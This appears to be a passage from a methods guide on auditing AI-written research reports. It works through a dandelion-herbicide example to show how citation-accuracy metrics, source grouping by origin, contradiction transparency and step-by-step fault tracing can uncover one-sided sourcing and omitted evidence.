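| Regulator's safety assessment | 3 |
| Consumer magazine | 2 |

The article passes all eight of DeepTRACE's checks:

- It isn't one-sided by DeepTRACE's definition, because 31 claims favour Verdacide and three go against it (26 are neutral). It therefore can't be overconfident either.
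- 60 of 64 statements are relevant, or 94%.
- It cites every source that it lists.
- Only five of the 60 claims lack support from any listed source, or 8%.
- Eight of the ten sources are necessary, since one shop's reprint would do for all three.
- 37 of the 40 citations are accurate, or 93%.
- Those 37 are 53% of the 70 accurate citations that the article could have made.

The article looks more one-sided when the reviewer counts its claims. Averaging their labels, as the stance score does for whole answers, gives (31 − 3)/60, or +0.47. The three claims against Verdacide are that it smells, doesn't work in the rain and costs more than some rivals.

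Next, the reviewer groups the sources by origin. The maker's three sites account for 22 citations, and the shops' reprints of the maker's material add six more.

| Sources grouped by | Largest share of citations | Source dominance | Narrative monopolization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address | 22.5% | 7.3 | 50% |
| Owner | 55% | 25.6 | 87.5% |
| Origin | 70% | 36.7 | 87.5% |

When sources are grouped by web address, the article's dominance score is similar to those of commercial research agents. Grouping them by origin makes the score five times as high, and the maker's material appears in seven of the eight sections. The HHI follows the same pattern. It is what the article would get if its citations were split equally among about seven sources when grouped by address, three by owner and two by origin.

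Ten of the 28 citations are acceptable because they support facts that the maker decides or must declare, such as the dose and the price. The other 18 support claims about how well Verdacide works, how safe it is and how it compares with other methods. These claims need independent sources.

The reviewer then checks whether the cited sources disagree. In *From Fluent to Verifiable*, Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called contradiction transparency, the share of conflicts between sources that a report discloses. They illustrate it with an example but haven't tested it on real reports. Here the reviewer finds four conflicts. The maker says that Verdacide gets rid of dandelions for good, beats mowing, is harmless to bees and treats an average garden with one box. The trial report contradicts the first two claims, and the consumer magazine contradicts the last two. The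 article discloses only the conflict over how much one box treats, so it scores 25%.

To decide which step to repeat, the reviewer needs to know where the missing evidence was. Finding out is much easier if the system logged the pages it retrieved.

| Fault | Where the evidence was | Step to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| No mention that most dandelions grew back by spring, or that mowing higher did as well | In the trial report, which the article cites four times | Drafting |
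| No mention of the possible harm to bees | In the consumer magazine, which the article cites twice | Drafting |
| 18 claims about performance, safety or rival methods rest on the maker | In independent tests that the system retrieved but ranked below the maker's pages | Sifting, after grouping sources by origin |
| Nobody argues for leaving dandelions alone | Not in the log, but a new search finds a wildlife charity's page | Searching |

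The system should repeat the earliest faulty step first, because new search results change which pages are available for sifting and drafting. Without a log, the reviewer can't tell whether the search missed a page or the sifting removed it, so the reviewer should start again from the search. If the log also recorded how likely the agent was to pick each page, CESS could estimate the slant of the pages the agent didn't read.

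In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) show why it helps to trace faults rather than guess. They examined AI-Q, an open-source Nvidia system in which several agents pass notes to an orchestrator, which writes the report. The agents that wrote research notes made mistakes in 70.8% of the sentences sampled, and the orchestrator in only 30.9%. Yet 84.7% of the citation errors in the finished reports began with the orchestrator.

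Telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation raised the share of claims that their citations supported from 64.5% to 69.6%. The standard errors were three to four points, so some of that increase could be chance. Hirsch and colleagues traced errors back from sentences in the report, but an omission leaves no sentence to trace, so a reviewer looking for omissions has to start from the list of what the article should contain.

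### Where a person has to decide

A model can do a first pass at splitting claims and checking citations. Hirsch and colleagues compared their automatic checker with people on 50 sentences, and the two agreed on 76%. That is good enough to show a reviewer where to look, but a person should recheck any claim that the verdict on the article depends on.

Models are less useful for judging whether an article is neutral. The four models used as judges in the Grokipedia study all gave the same rating to only 24% of articles, and some were far stricter than others. They agreed on which encyclopedia was more biased, so a model may be able to compare two drafts even if its rating of a single draft is unreliable. Vlahos and colleagues didn't compare the models' ratings with human ratings.

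Someone also has to choose the standard. A ratio of 31 claims to three would be reasonable if the trial had found that Verdacide worked permanently and that mowing did nothing. The dandelion article is at fault because its ratio doesn't match the evidence, and a checker needs some knowledge of the evidence to see this. A count also gives every claim equal weight, so it takes judgement to see that a smell is a less important drawback than regrowth.

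A person may also need to check who owns a source. A manufacturer might run a site called "Dandelion Facts" without putting its name on it, and a model that finds no owner may treat the site as independent. A reviewer can look for a postal address or company registration that the site shares with the manufacturer, and should record the owner as unknown if neither turns up.

Rasheed and colleagues suggest measuring the time these checks take in minutes per claim. At three minutes each, 60 claims take three hours. A reviewer with less time should read the best independent source in full instead of checking a few claims from every source. For the dandelion article, that source is the trial report. Reading it would reveal the regrowth and the result for mowing, which a check of its four citations could miss.
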